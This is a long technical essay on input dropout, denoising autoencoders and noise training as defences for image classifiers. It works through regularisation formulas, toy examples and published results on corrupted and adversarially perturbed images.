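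These results look better than the mixed ones Vincent and colleagues got in 2010 from masking without a restoration task. Srivastava and colleagues say that rescaling the weights let them use much more noise than denoising autoencoders could, and they give 5% as the typical best level for those autoencoders. They probably overstate the difference, since the best settings in the 2008 denoising benchmark masked between 10% and 40% of the input. All of these experiments, like the denoising benchmark, measured accuracy on clean inputs rather than perturbed ones.

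### Random masks as a penalty on weights

For a linear model with squared loss, the average effect of the masks has an exact formula. The model's output is Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on pixel i, and t is the target. On a masked image the output becomes Σ wᵢmᵢxᵢ. Its average over all masks equals the clean output, because each multiplier averages 1. The variance of each multiplier is

(1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² − 1 = p/(1 − p)

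Since the draws are independent, the variances of the separate terms add up, and the output has variance p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ². The average squared distance of a random number from a target is the squared distance of its mean from the target, plus its variance. Therefore

E[ (t − Σ wᵢmᵢxᵢ)² ] = (t − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The average loss on masked images is the clean loss plus a penalty proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the drop rate. This factor is 0.11 at a drop rate of 10%, 0.25 at 20%, 1 at 50% and 4 at 80%. Ridge regression also adds a penalty on squared weights to least squares, but here the penalty on each weight is proportional to the squared brightness of its pixel.

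Input dropout spreads weight over pixels that carry the same information because of the penalty. The clean loss depends only on the total contribution of these pixels, but the penalty depends on the sum of their squared contributions, which for a fixed total is smallest when the contributions are equal.

### Two pixels with the same information

Suppose that an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, that the target is 1 and that p = 0.2. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give the correct output on the clean image. They differ on masked ones:

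| Pixels kept | Probability | Output with weights (1, 0) | Output with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| First only | 16% | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Second only | 16% | 0 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 4% | 0 | 0 |

The average squared error is 0.25 for (1, 0) and 0.125 for (0.5, 0.5). The formula gives the same numbers: 0.25 × (1² + 0²) = 0.25 and 0.25 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.125.

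Slightly smaller weights do better still. With the same weight w on both pixels, the average loss is

(1 − 2w)² + 0.25 × 2w²

which has its minimum at w = 4/9, where the loss is 0.111. The output on the clean image is then 0.89 instead of 1, so the model accepts a small error on clean images in exchange for less variation on masked ones.

If the first pixel goes dead after training, the output of the (1, 0) model falls from 1 to 0, while that of the (4/9, 4/9) model falls from 0.89 to 0.44. The drop is smaller when there are more copies of the pixel. With ten identical pixels, the best weights are about 0.098 each, and one dead pixel lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.88. Input dropout relies on redundancy already in the image, so it can't give this protection when only one pixel is informative. The best weight is then 0.8, and the output is still 0 when that pixel is missing.

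An ordinary ridge penalty, which is the same for every weight, would also split the weight evenly in this example, but the two penalties give different results when the pixels differ in brightness. If the second pixel is 0.5 instead of 1, input dropout doubles its weight to 8/9, so both pixels still contribute 4/9. An ordinary ridge penalty with the same factor of 0.25 gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so the dimmer pixel contributes only a quarter as much as the brighter one.

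The formula describes an average over all masks, but training uses one random mask at a time. Clara and colleagues show that even in a linear model, if the learning rate is fixed, the weights keep some randomness however long training continues. The averaged loss doesn't account for this randomness. The discrepancy disappears if the trainer averages the weights over many steps.

### Noise and smoothness

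Other kinds of input noise also act as penalties. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed small random noise with mean zero and the same variance σ² at every input. He expanded the network's output f around the clean input, much as one approximates a curve by its tangent and curvature. For squared loss, training with the noise then leads to approximately the same network as minimising

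clean loss + σ² · Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Each term in the sum is the squared slope of the output with respect to one input. The penalty favours smooth functions, whose output changes little when the input changes a little. Bishop's expansion also has a curvature term, but it vanishes at the minimum, to this order of approximation. The result assumes small noise and a large data set.

Masking noise isn't the same size everywhere, because its variance at a pixel is p/(1 − p) · xᵢ². Putting that in place of σ² gives the penalty

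p/(1 − p) · Σ xᵢ² (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

In a linear model, each slope is the weight, so this is the exact penalty derived above. The factor xᵢ² makes the penalty depend on how bright each pixel is. In the toy classifier, the top-left and bottom-right pixels have weights of 2 and −2, so the same small change to either one shifts the score by the same amount. Each accounts for 40% of Bishop's penalty, but the bright top-left pixel accounts for 74% of the dropout penalty and the dark bottom-right pixel for 10%. A completely black pixel contributes nothing, whatever its weight, because masking it changes nothing. Input dropout therefore does little to make the network insensitive to small changes in dark parts of the image.

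### A penalty that adapts to the data

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared loss. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the penalty for logistic regression, a linear score passed through the logistic function, as in the toy classifier. If q is the predicted probability on the clean image, the penalty for that image is approximately

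½ · p/(1 − p) · q(1 − q) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The new factor, q(1 − q), is 0.25 when the classifier gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. Large weights are therefore penalised less where they make the prediction confident. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct labels, so Wager and colleagues used unlabelled film reviews to estimate it more accurately, which improved their review classifier.

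Dropout doesn't penalise a weight on images where its input is zero, so it favours inputs that are rarely active but informative when they are. Wager and colleagues built a simulation with 50 informative inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases that contained some signal, compared with 66% for an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Over all test cases, the figures were 55% and 53%.

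A classifier trained with dropout can keep a large weight on a rare input. This is useful for generalisation, but it means that dropout does not always spread weight evenly, and the prediction depends heavily on the rare input whenever it appears.

### Where the approximations break down

The formula for logistic regression is accurate at low drop rates. The toy classifier has only 16 possible masks, so the exact penalty is easy to calculate:

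| Drop rate | Exact penalty | Approximate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.329 | 0.382 |
| 80% | 0.834 | 1.530 |

At 80% the approximation is nearly double the true value. Wager and colleagues found the same tendency to overestimate when the classifier is undecided, and a tendency to underestimate when it is very confident.

The second error can be large. Suppose a classifier has one pixel of brightness 1, a weight of 10 and no constant, so that it is almost certain of its label. At p = 0.2, the approximate penalty is 0.0006. But a fifth of the time the pixel is missing, so the score is 0 and the classifier gives each label a probability of one half, with a loss of 0.69. The exact penalty is 0.139. Raising the weight to 100 or 1,000 barely increases it, because a missing pixel still only brings the score to 0. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long,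 2014) studies when the dropout penalty stays bounded like this as the weights grow. A penalty on squared weights always grows with the weights, so it keeps them small more reliably than dropout does.

Hidden layers add another problem. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. Rescaling preserves the average input to a ReLU but not always its average output. Suppose a hidden unit applies a ReLU to x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. When both pixels are 1, its output without dropout is 0.5. With dropout at p = 0.2 and rescaling, the ReLU's input is 1.0 when both pixels survive and negative otherwise, so the average output rises to 0.64 × 1.0 = 0.64. Later layers receive these shifted values and may shift them again. Srivastava and colleagues warn that approximations developed for logistic regression rest on assumptions that become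 weaker with each added layer.

High drop rates worsen the fit even in the two-pixel example, where the mathematics is exact. The output on the clean image falls from 0.89 at p = 0.2 to 0.67 at p = 0.5 and 0.33 at p = 0.8, although the target is 1 throughout. Srivastava and colleagues saw a similar effect when they dropped most of the hidden units of an MNIST network. The training error rose along with the test error, so the network was failing to fit even its training data. With 90% of the units dropped, the test error was 2.7%, and a much larger network reduced it to 1.7%.

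### What a 2026 analysis proves

*Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses input masking in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and squared loss. The masks multiply each pixel by a random number from a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation κ (kappa), so every non-zero pixel becomes somewhat brighter or darker and almost none becomes exactly zero. These Gaussian masks have the same mean and variance as dropout masks when κ² = p/(1 − p), where p is the drop rate, so a drop rate of 20% corresponds to κ = 0.5.

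Gaussian masks may be a reasonable substitute for dropout masks. Srivastava and colleagues compared the two at matched variance, applying them to both the input and hidden layers, and found MNIST errors of 0.95% with Gaussian masks and 1.08% with dropout masks. On CIFAR-10 the errors were 12.5% and 12.6%.

Kolomyaki and colleagues prove two main results. One is that the average loss on masked inputs splits into three parts:

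- the loss of a smoothed version of the network, in which the sharp corner of each ReLU is rounded off
- a penalty that depends on the data
- an error term, with a bound that shrinks as κ does

The penalty has nearly the same form as the one from Bishop's expansion. At each pixel, it squares the product of the brightness and the approximate slope of the output. The link between masking and brightness-weighted smoothness therefore holds for at least one kind of network with a hidden layer as well as for linear models.

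The other result is that, when training uses a new mask at every step, the average loss on the clean training images shrinks by at least a constant factor per step until it approaches a floor. The bound on that floor depends on κ and the size of the starting weights, among other things, and making both small enough brings it as close to zero as desired. In a simulation with 500 synthetic examples, the loss levelled off as predicted, at higher values for larger κ. The simulated network had only 100 hidden units, far fewer than the theorem requires, so the behaviour can occur outside the cases the proof covers.

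The assumptions are restrictive:

- Only the first layer trains. The weights of the second layer stay fixed at +1 or −1, apart from a common scaling factor.
- The required number of hidden units grows with the fourth power of the number of training examples, so doubling the data multiplies it by 16. In networks this wide, each unit's weights barely move from their starting values.
- The noise must be small. In simulations, the formula for the smoothed ReLU matched the measured average up to κ of about 0.2, which corresponds to a drop rate of only 4%.

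The convergence theorem is about the loss on clean training images and doesn't bound the error on damaged or attacked ones. Kolomyaki and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with masked inputs and tested them on clean images. A network with one hidden layer gained a little accuracy at κ = 0.2 but fell to 49.88% at κ = 1.8. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, stayed at about 71% at κ = 0.2 and lost accuracy at higher values. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) describes the theory of step-by-step training with dropout as little developed, and the 2026 results cover only a small part of it.

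### What a zeroed pixel resembles

A zeroed pixel closely matches a dead sensor element if zero means black, but often it doesn't. Srivastava and colleagues first shifted the colour values in photographs of house numbers to average zero, so setting a value to zero made it average, whereas a dead element would give a strongly negative value. They also masked each colour value separately, so a pixel could lose its red and keep its green and blue.

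Occlusion, in which an object blocks part of the view, also removes information, but it removes neighbouring pixels together. Masks that drop each pixel independently almost never do this. At a drop rate of 20%, the chance of losing a given 3 by 3 block is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, so the network nearly always has an intact neighbour to use. The blocking object also adds its own colours, which may suggest a wrong label. Masks that remove whole blocks are closer to real occlusion.

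Camera grain, blur and many deliberate attacks change nearly every pixel by a small amount. Input dropout does not directly train the classifier on such changes. At p = 0.2, the top-right pixel of the four-pixel image can become 0 or 0.25, but never the 0.35 produced by the chosen change of ±0.15. Rescaling alters the surviving pixels, but it brightens them all by the same factor and leaves black pixels black. Spreading the weight across pixels limits the damage from losing any one of them, but a change to every pixel affects the output through all the weights at once.

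## How well do the two defences cope with accidental corruption?

Training on corrupted inputs works well when later inputs have the same corruption, and less reliably when the corruption is different. Missing pixels are the simplest case because training can reproduce the damage exactly.

### Preparing for the worst deletion

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, published two years before the denoising autoencoder got its name, Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered classifiers that lose some of their inputs after training. Their examples included a camera whose pixels die over time and a spam filter that relies on words that stop appearing in spam. Because nobody knows which inputs will go missing, and they may not go missing at random, Globerson and Roweis trained against the most harmful deletion possible.

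Their classifier computes a linear score, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y × score), which is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1. Pixel j contributes y·wⱼxⱼ to the correct side, so the most harmful way to delete K pixels is to remove the K largest contributions:

worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y × score + sum of the K largest y·wⱼxⱼ)

Training minimises half the sum of squared weights plus a constant C times the total worst-case loss. With K = 0 this is an ordinary support vector machine.

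In the four-pixel image, the pixels contribute 1.6, −0.2, 0.7 and −0.6 to the toy classifier's score, and the constant subtracts 0.8. Deleting one pixel has these effects:

| Deleted pixel | Score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Top left | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Top right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom right | 1.3 | 0 |

For K = 1, worst-case training uses the loss of 1.9. The average over the four possible deletions is only 0.75.

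Globerson and Roweis tested the method on pairs of MNIST digits, choosing the 12 pairs on which a support vector machine had an error rate above 5%. They trained on 50 intact images per digit, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images, and repeated this with 20 random samples of the data. They published the error rates only as curves, on a scale from 10% to 40%. Both methods made more errors as more pixels were deleted, but the worst-case classifier's error rate rose more slowly.

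The best K was much smaller than the number of pixels deleted. When 50 pixels were missing from images of 4s and 7s, raising K helped only up to about 25. Deleting random pixels does less harm per pixel than deleting chosen ones, and on MNIST the random pixels are often already blank, so deleting them changes nothing. Deleting 50 chosen pixels could make a 5 look much like a 3.

In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) set a harder test in which an adversary also picks the deletions at test time. When every pixel counted equally towards the adversary's deletion limit, even a low limit was enough to defeat all the classifiers they tried on MNIST. They then made informative pixels count for more, reasoning that an engineer could give those pixels more reliable sensors. With this weighting, their methods did better on handwritten digits than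 both a support vector machine and a 2008 successor to the Globerson and Roweis method.

Dekel and colleagues capped the size of the largest weight instead of penalising squared weights. The cap pushes a classifier to use many inputs. Their method's advantage over the 2008 method disappeared on a data set of tumour measurements with 10 inputs and one of emails with 57. They attribute this to a lack of redundancy among the inputs.

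### Averaging over random deletions

*Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2013) defines the training loss as the average over all random deletions. Input dropout estimates this average by drawing masks. The paper's method, marginalised corrupted features (MCF), calculates the average or a bound on it directly, which amounts to training on infinitely many corrupted copies of each image.

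For a linear model with squared loss, the average is the clean loss plus the dropout penalty. The exponential loss, e^(−y × score), also has an exact average, because the score is a sum and its exponential is therefore a product. If q is the drop rate, each pixel supplies one factor:

q + (1 − q) · e^(−y·wⱼxⱼ)

The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y × score)), has no such formula, but the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average loss is at most log(1 + the product of the factors). For the four-pixel image with q = 0.5 and no rescaling, the bound is 0.94, and the true average over all 16 masks is 0.82. Minimising this bound was slower than ordinary training because each gradient took about ten times as long to compute.

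The longer paper, *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014), uses book reviews to compare training on explicitly corrupted copies with training on the exact average loss over all possible corruptions. The error fell as the number of copies per review rose to 256, and was lowest with the exact average. This average can be calculated for linear classifiers, but it has no simple formula in a deep network, so training has to use random masks.

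Van der Maaten and colleagues also trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images and deleted up to 90% of the pixels from the test images. With half the pixels missing, MCF improved performance by 40% for the squared loss, 47% for the exponential loss and 60% for the logistic loss. These are presumably relative reductions in error, since most of the error rates were below 50%.

MCF with the logistic loss also did better than the worst-case method of Globerson and Roweis at every deletion rate. The choice of loss doesn't explain this, because the hinge loss did better than the logistic loss without any protection. The other two MCF classifiers did better than the worst-case method only when many pixels were missing.

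Worst-case training can be too cautious when only one pixel is informative. With K = 1, the imagined adversary always deletes that pixel, so giving it weight never lowers the loss, and the penalty on squared weights drives its weight to zero. With random deletion at a rate of 20%, the best weight in the earlier squared-loss example was 0.8, so the classifier can still use the pixel in the 80% of cases where it survives.

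The MNIST comparison favours MCF in one respect, because the test deletions were random, as in its training. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how MCF would handle deletions that someone chooses. Van der Maaten and colleagues also chose every method's settings separately for each deletion rate, using validation images with the same share of pixels missing. To expect similar results, a user would need to be able to estimate how many pixels will fail.

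### From one noise to another

Images from a camera in use will also have grain, fog and blur, and nobody can train on every possible corruption. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested how far protection against some corruptions extends to others. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose a category.

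Networks trained only on ordinary photographs did worse than people on nearly every distortion. One of them labelled almost all images with strong noise as "bottle". Geirhos and colleagues then trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions, and each network did better than people on the distortion it was trained on.

The improvement didn't carry over between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which adds a random amount, drawn evenly from a fixed range, to every pixel. A network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other, although the two look much alike to people.

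Adding more kinds of distortion to the training didn't solve the problem. Two more networks were trained on eight kinds of images, with either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise left out. They did well on every kind of image in their training but scored only about 11 to 14% on the omitted noise. Networks trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%, so the images still contained enough information to classify them.

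These results suggest that a network can learn to undo one noise distribution without learning to tolerate noise in general. The test conditions were also severe. Before adding uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues converted each image to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30%, which made the noise more than three times as strong relative to the image.

### A standard test for corruption

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, made such comparisons easier. It has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Rusak, Schott and colleagues used the average accuracy over all types and severities as their main score in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020).

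Some papers report a relative measure instead, the corruption error. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, define it for one corruption as

corruption error = (sum of the model's errors at the five severities) / (the same sum for a baseline model)

If a model's errors are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40% and the baseline's are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, the corruption error is 150/250, or 60%. Dividing by the baseline's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating an average over corruption types.

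Rusak and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that had already been trained on ImageNet. They added Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. They tried nine noise levels and got the best results with a standard deviation of about 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

The table compares this with other training methods. Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, so the last column can be calculated from the two averages before it, but its values are approximate.

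| Training | Clean accuracy | All 15 corruptions | The 12 that aren't noise | The 3 noise types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 27% |
| Gaussian noise, one level (0.5) | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 59% |
| Gaussian noise, five levels from the test | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 65% |
| Gaussian noise in small patches | 76.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% | 43% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 40% |

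Much of the gain from noise training is on noise, as expected, since the test includes Gaussian noise. But accuracy on the other 12 corruptions also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 points. Training at the five noise levels used in the test gave better results on noise but worse results on everything else.

AugMix, which mixes several randomly edited versions of each image, did best on the 12 corruptions that aren't noise. Its designers left out edits that resemble the test corruptions, but Rusak and colleagues point out that one remaining edit, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks similar to JPEG compression.

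None of the networks in the table was trained with input dropout. The most similar noise that Rusak and colleagues tested is speckle noise, which varies more at bright pixels than at dark ones and leaves black pixels black, as do the Gaussian input masks in the 2026 analysis. Training with speckle noise raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 46.4%, although speckle noise isn't one of the 15 test corruptions. This makes it plausible that input dropout would help too, but unlike a dropout mask, speckle noise changes nearly every non-black pixel by a different amount.

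### Why the findings differ

Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2018 results mainly to the far more severe noise that Geirhos and colleagues used. The experiments also differed in other ways. Rusak and colleagues started from a network that already classified photographs well and kept half of every batch clean, so the network could adapt existing features instead of learning to classify noisy images from scratch. Other researchers, who trained a different network from scratch with a random noise level for each image, had found only a small improvement.

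The tests also set different standards for success. In the experiment of Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained without one noise type had to cope with a heavy version of it. On ImageNet-C, a gain of 4.8 points across blur, weather and digital effects counts as success, although the network still misclassifies more than half of those images. The 2018 networks may also have gained a little on some unfamiliar distortions, and Geirhos and colleagues report slight improvements in a few cases.

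It isn't obvious why noise should help with blur or snow at all. One plausible reason is that strong noise hides fine detail, so the network has to rely more on large shapes, which many other corruptions leave visible. Two further results fit this explanation:

- Training on photographs repainted in other visual styles, which makes texture a poor guide to the label, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C to 45.2%. It reduced clean accuracy to 74.6%.
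- Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate the noise that confused the classifier most. When this noise could form small local patterns, accuracy on snow was higher than when every pixel varied independently.

Combining the patterned noise with repainted photographs gave the best score in the comparison, 52.6%. Noise training still did worse than some alternatives on motion blur and zoom blur.

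Trinh and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. For each classifier, they applied one type of corruption to half of each training batch. The classifiers became more accurate on the corruption they were trained on, but sometimes less accurate on clean images and other corruptions. Training on zoom blur helped most on average, but it lowered accuracy on clean images and on images with altered brightness.

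Adversarial training reduced a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, and Rusak and colleagues found particularly large losses on fog and low contrast. A larger ResNet-152 lost ten points. Researchers had reported gains from adversarial training on smaller data sets, so its effect depends on the setting, but resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes doesn't guarantee resistance to weather effects such as fog.

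### Damage to whole blocks

Cutout, a common variation on input dropout, sets a square region of the image to a constant value to imitate an object blocking part of the camera's view.

Training with block masks prepares a network for missing regions, but the masks leave the rest of the image unchanged. Fog, blur and low contrast affect the whole image, so the network has no undamaged part to rely on. For example, fog might turn the four-pixel image (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) into (0.65, 0.35, 0.6, 0.4) by moving every pixel halfway towards mid-grey. A classifier trained to ignore a missing block has no basis for giving any one of these values less weight than the others.

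The closest comparison to Cutout in the table is Gaussian noise confined to small patches. It raised accuracy on the 12 corruptions that aren't noise by 1.4 points, compared with 4.8 for noise over the whole image. Patch noise adds random values instead of blanking out the patch, so this is only indirect evidence about Cutout, but it suggests that damage to part of an image is weaker preparation for damage to all of it.

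### Restore the image or train the classifier?

A denoising autoencoder leaves the classifier unchanged, so one denoiser can work with several classifiers. This is useful when a classifier takes a lot of compute to retrain or belongs to somebody else.

A denoiser can't recover information that the corruption has destroyed, because its only input is the corrupted image. A single, sufficiently flexible classifier could learn to give corrupted images the same labels as a denoiser followed by a classifier. On a known corruption, the best classifier trained on corrupted images is therefore at least as accurate as the best combination of denoiser and classifier. Real networks fall short of the best possible, so denoising first may still be more accurate in practice.

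The toy classifier shows both a success and a failure. Suppose that a mask removes the top-left pixel and leaves (0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3). If the original value was v, the score on the clean image was 2v − 0.9, so the correct label is "bright on the left" when v is above 0.45. The table gives the accuracy of three systems for two sets of possible originals:

| Possible values of the missing pixel | Classifier alone | Best denoiser, then classifier | Best classifier trained on masked images |
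|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (75% of images) or 0.4 (25%) | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 (60% of images) or 0.1 (40%) | 40% | 40% | 60% |

In the first row, the denoiser restores the pixel to its average value of 0.7, and the classifier outputs the more common label. In the second row, the average is 0.34. This value minimises the expected squared error, but it is below 0.45, so the classifier outputs the less common label. Training the classifier on masked images avoids the problem because the classifier's loss, unlike the denoiser's, depends on the label.

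Denoisers can remove real detail for a related reason. Suppose that a feature of the image, such as the strength of a texture, varies around zero like a bell curve with variance v, and that Gaussian noise of variance σ² covers it. Applying the earlier formula for the best denoiser, x̃ + σ²∇ log q(x̃), gives

restored value = v/(v + σ²) × noisy value

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a coarse pattern with a standard deviation of 0.2 keeps 80% of its strength after denoising, because 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. A faint texture with a standard deviation of 0.02 keeps only about 4%, because the denoiser's input is mostly noise when the texture is that weak.

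Removing faint texture adds little squared error, but it can greatly affect classification. A classifier that tells animals apart by their fur would receive smooth patches that it never saw in training. Rusak and colleagues cite evidence that ImageNet networks depend heavily on texture. In this example, a classifier trained on the denoiser's output could recover some of the loss by learning to amplify the remaining texture. However, retraining the classifier gives up one of the main advantages of restoring inputs before classifying them.

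Using both methods together doesn't necessarily help. Putting a denoiser in front of a classifier trained on noisy images can create a mismatch, because the classifier then receives smoothed images.

### What stronger training leaves to gain

Later work has looked for protection that doesn't depend on choosing one corruption. The method of Trinh and colleagues multiplies every weight in the network by a random number close to 1 during training. It rests on a simple identity. If the input to a weight w changes from x to x + ε, the product changes as though the weight had changed instead:

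w(x + ε) = w(1 + ε/x) · x

A dead pixel has the same effect as multiplying all the weights that leave it by 0, which is also what input dropout does. Brightening the top-right pixel of the four-pixel image from 0.2 to 0.35 has the same effect as multiplying its weights by 1.75. No weight factor can reproduce a change to a pixel whose value is 0, so neither random weight factors nor dropout masks can imitate specks of light on a black background.

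Trinh and colleagues compared this method with ordinary dropout of hidden units on ImageNet-C. The comparison included a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches:

| Network and training | Error with dropout | Error with random weight factors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 61.7% | 58.6% |
| Small vision transformer, basic training | 66.9% | 55.6% |
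| Small vision transformer, longer training with varied image edits | 44.7% | 43.2% |

The image edits included blending pairs of photographs and randomly changing colour and shape. Together with longer training, they lowered the error of the transformer trained with dropout by 22 points. Random weight factors then lowered it by only another 1.5 points. The transformer results come from single training runs, so the small difference is less certain than the large ones.

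In 2021, Mintun and colleagues raised the concern that such edits may work only because they resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They built a test set of ten new corruptions that remained hard for networks trained with popular edits. In the transformer experiment, however, the error on this test set fell from 64.8% to 40.9% with dropout, much as it did on ImageNet-C, so at least some of the protection extended beyond the original benchmark.

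More training data and larger networks also reduce errors on corrupted images, as Rusak and colleagues noted in 2020. A large pretrained model has probably seen many blurred, grainy and compressed photographs, so training with extra noise may help it less than it helped a ResNet-50. Missing pixels may be an exception, because ordinary photographs rarely have a large share of their pixels deleted at random. If a sensor is likely to fail in that way, masking still provides training examples that ordinary photographs don't.

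## Does practice on random corruption prepare a network for a deliberate attack?

Training a network on noise protects it against similar noise, but an attacker who changes each pixel by as much as the noise does can move the output much further. The difference is easy to calculate for a linear model.

### Random signs cancel out

Suppose that every pixel changes by e, some up and some down. The output of a linear model with weights wᵢ then shifts by

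Σ wᵢδᵢ, where each δᵢ is +e or −e

If the signs are random, many of the terms cancel. Each term has mean zero and variance e²wᵢ², and the terms are independent, so the typical (root-mean-square) shift is

random shift ≈ e · √(Σ wᵢ²)

An attacker picks the signs so that every term pushes the same way:

worst shift = e · Σ |wᵢ|

The random shift depends on the Euclidean norm of the weights, and the worst shift on the sum of their absolute values. The toy classifier has weights (2, −1, 1, −2) and a clean score of 0.7. At e = 0.15, the typical random shift is 0.47 and the worst shift is 0.9.

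The ratio of the worst shift to the random one ranges from 1, when a single pixel has all the weight, to the square root of the number of inputs, when all the weights are the same size. That maximum is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and about 388 for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image.

With 784 weights of equal size, a deliberately chosen change of 0.01 per pixel shifts the output as much as a typical random change of 0.28 per pixel. If the sign of each pixel's change is random, the chance of producing even half the largest possible shift is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. If the training noise is no larger per pixel than the attack, training will in practice never include an example that shifts the output as much as the attack does.

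### Two pixels under attack

Input dropout spreads weight over pixels that carry the same information. In the earlier two-pixel example, both pixels are 1 and so is the target, and the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give the correct output. The table shows how far different changes shift that output:

| Change | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the more damaging pixel | 1 | 0.5 |
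| Random change of ±0.1 at each pixel (typical shift) | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Worst change with an L2 length of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Worst change of ±0.1 at each pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Spreading the weight halves the damage from the worst deletion but does nothing against the worst L-infinity change. With 100 identical pixels, the worst deletion shifts the output by 0.01, while the worst L-infinity change shifts it by 0.1. No other choice of weights would make the L-infinity shift smaller, because the weights must add up to 1 to output 1 when every pixel is 1, so the sum of their absolute values can't be less than 1.

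If the pixels differ in brightness, input dropout can increase the L-infinity damage. When the second pixel is 0.5 instead of 1, training at a drop rate of 20% gives weights of 4/9 and 8/9. Their sum is 1.33, so a change of 0.1 at each pixel can shift the output by 0.13. A model with weights (1, 0), which ignores the dim pixel, would shift by only 0.1, but it would lose its whole output if the bright pixel failed.

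Input dropout is therefore better suited to missing pixels than to small changes spread over the whole image.

### Curved boundaries

A linear classifier separates its classes with a flat boundary, whereas a deep network's boundary can curve. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that a similar gap exists if the boundary is flat enough. If r is the L2 length of the shortest change that alters the label of an image with d input values, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as long as r to change the label, although the constants in this result are loose.

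They also considered an attacker who can only search a randomly chosen part of the space of possible changes. If that part has m dimensions, the shortest successful change has a length of about

√(d/m) · r

This is the ordinary attack when m = d and random noise when m = 1. A mostly random perturbation can still be dangerous, because an attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as r, which may be too faint to notice in a large photograph.

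Fawzi and colleagues define the boundary's flatness at a point by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side of it. The ball can be any size if the boundary is flat, but must be small if it bends sharply. Their theorem requires the ball's radius to be at least 5d/m times the distance from the image to the boundary, which is 500 times when m is 1% of d.

The researchers tested the formula on four networks, two trained on ImageNet and one each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images per network. When m was at least 1% of d, the average length of the shortest change was within 10% of the prediction. This is good evidence for the formula, but only indirect evidence that the boundaries are flat. Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where several classes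 met.

A network can have a flat boundary without behaving linearly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions, but not across them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that clean images and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this contradicts Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 explanation of adversarial examples. The finding does rule out the strict version of that explanation, in which the network is linear all the way from the image to its adversarial example. Fawzi and colleagues' result could still hold, because a path can cross many regions without the boundary bending much.

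### Noise of the same size as the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST images with random noise, then tested them against FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. For the first network, they randomly added +0.25 or −0.25 to each pixel. For the second, they added an amount drawn uniformly from between those limits.

| Training | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
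|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random amounts from −0.25 to 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
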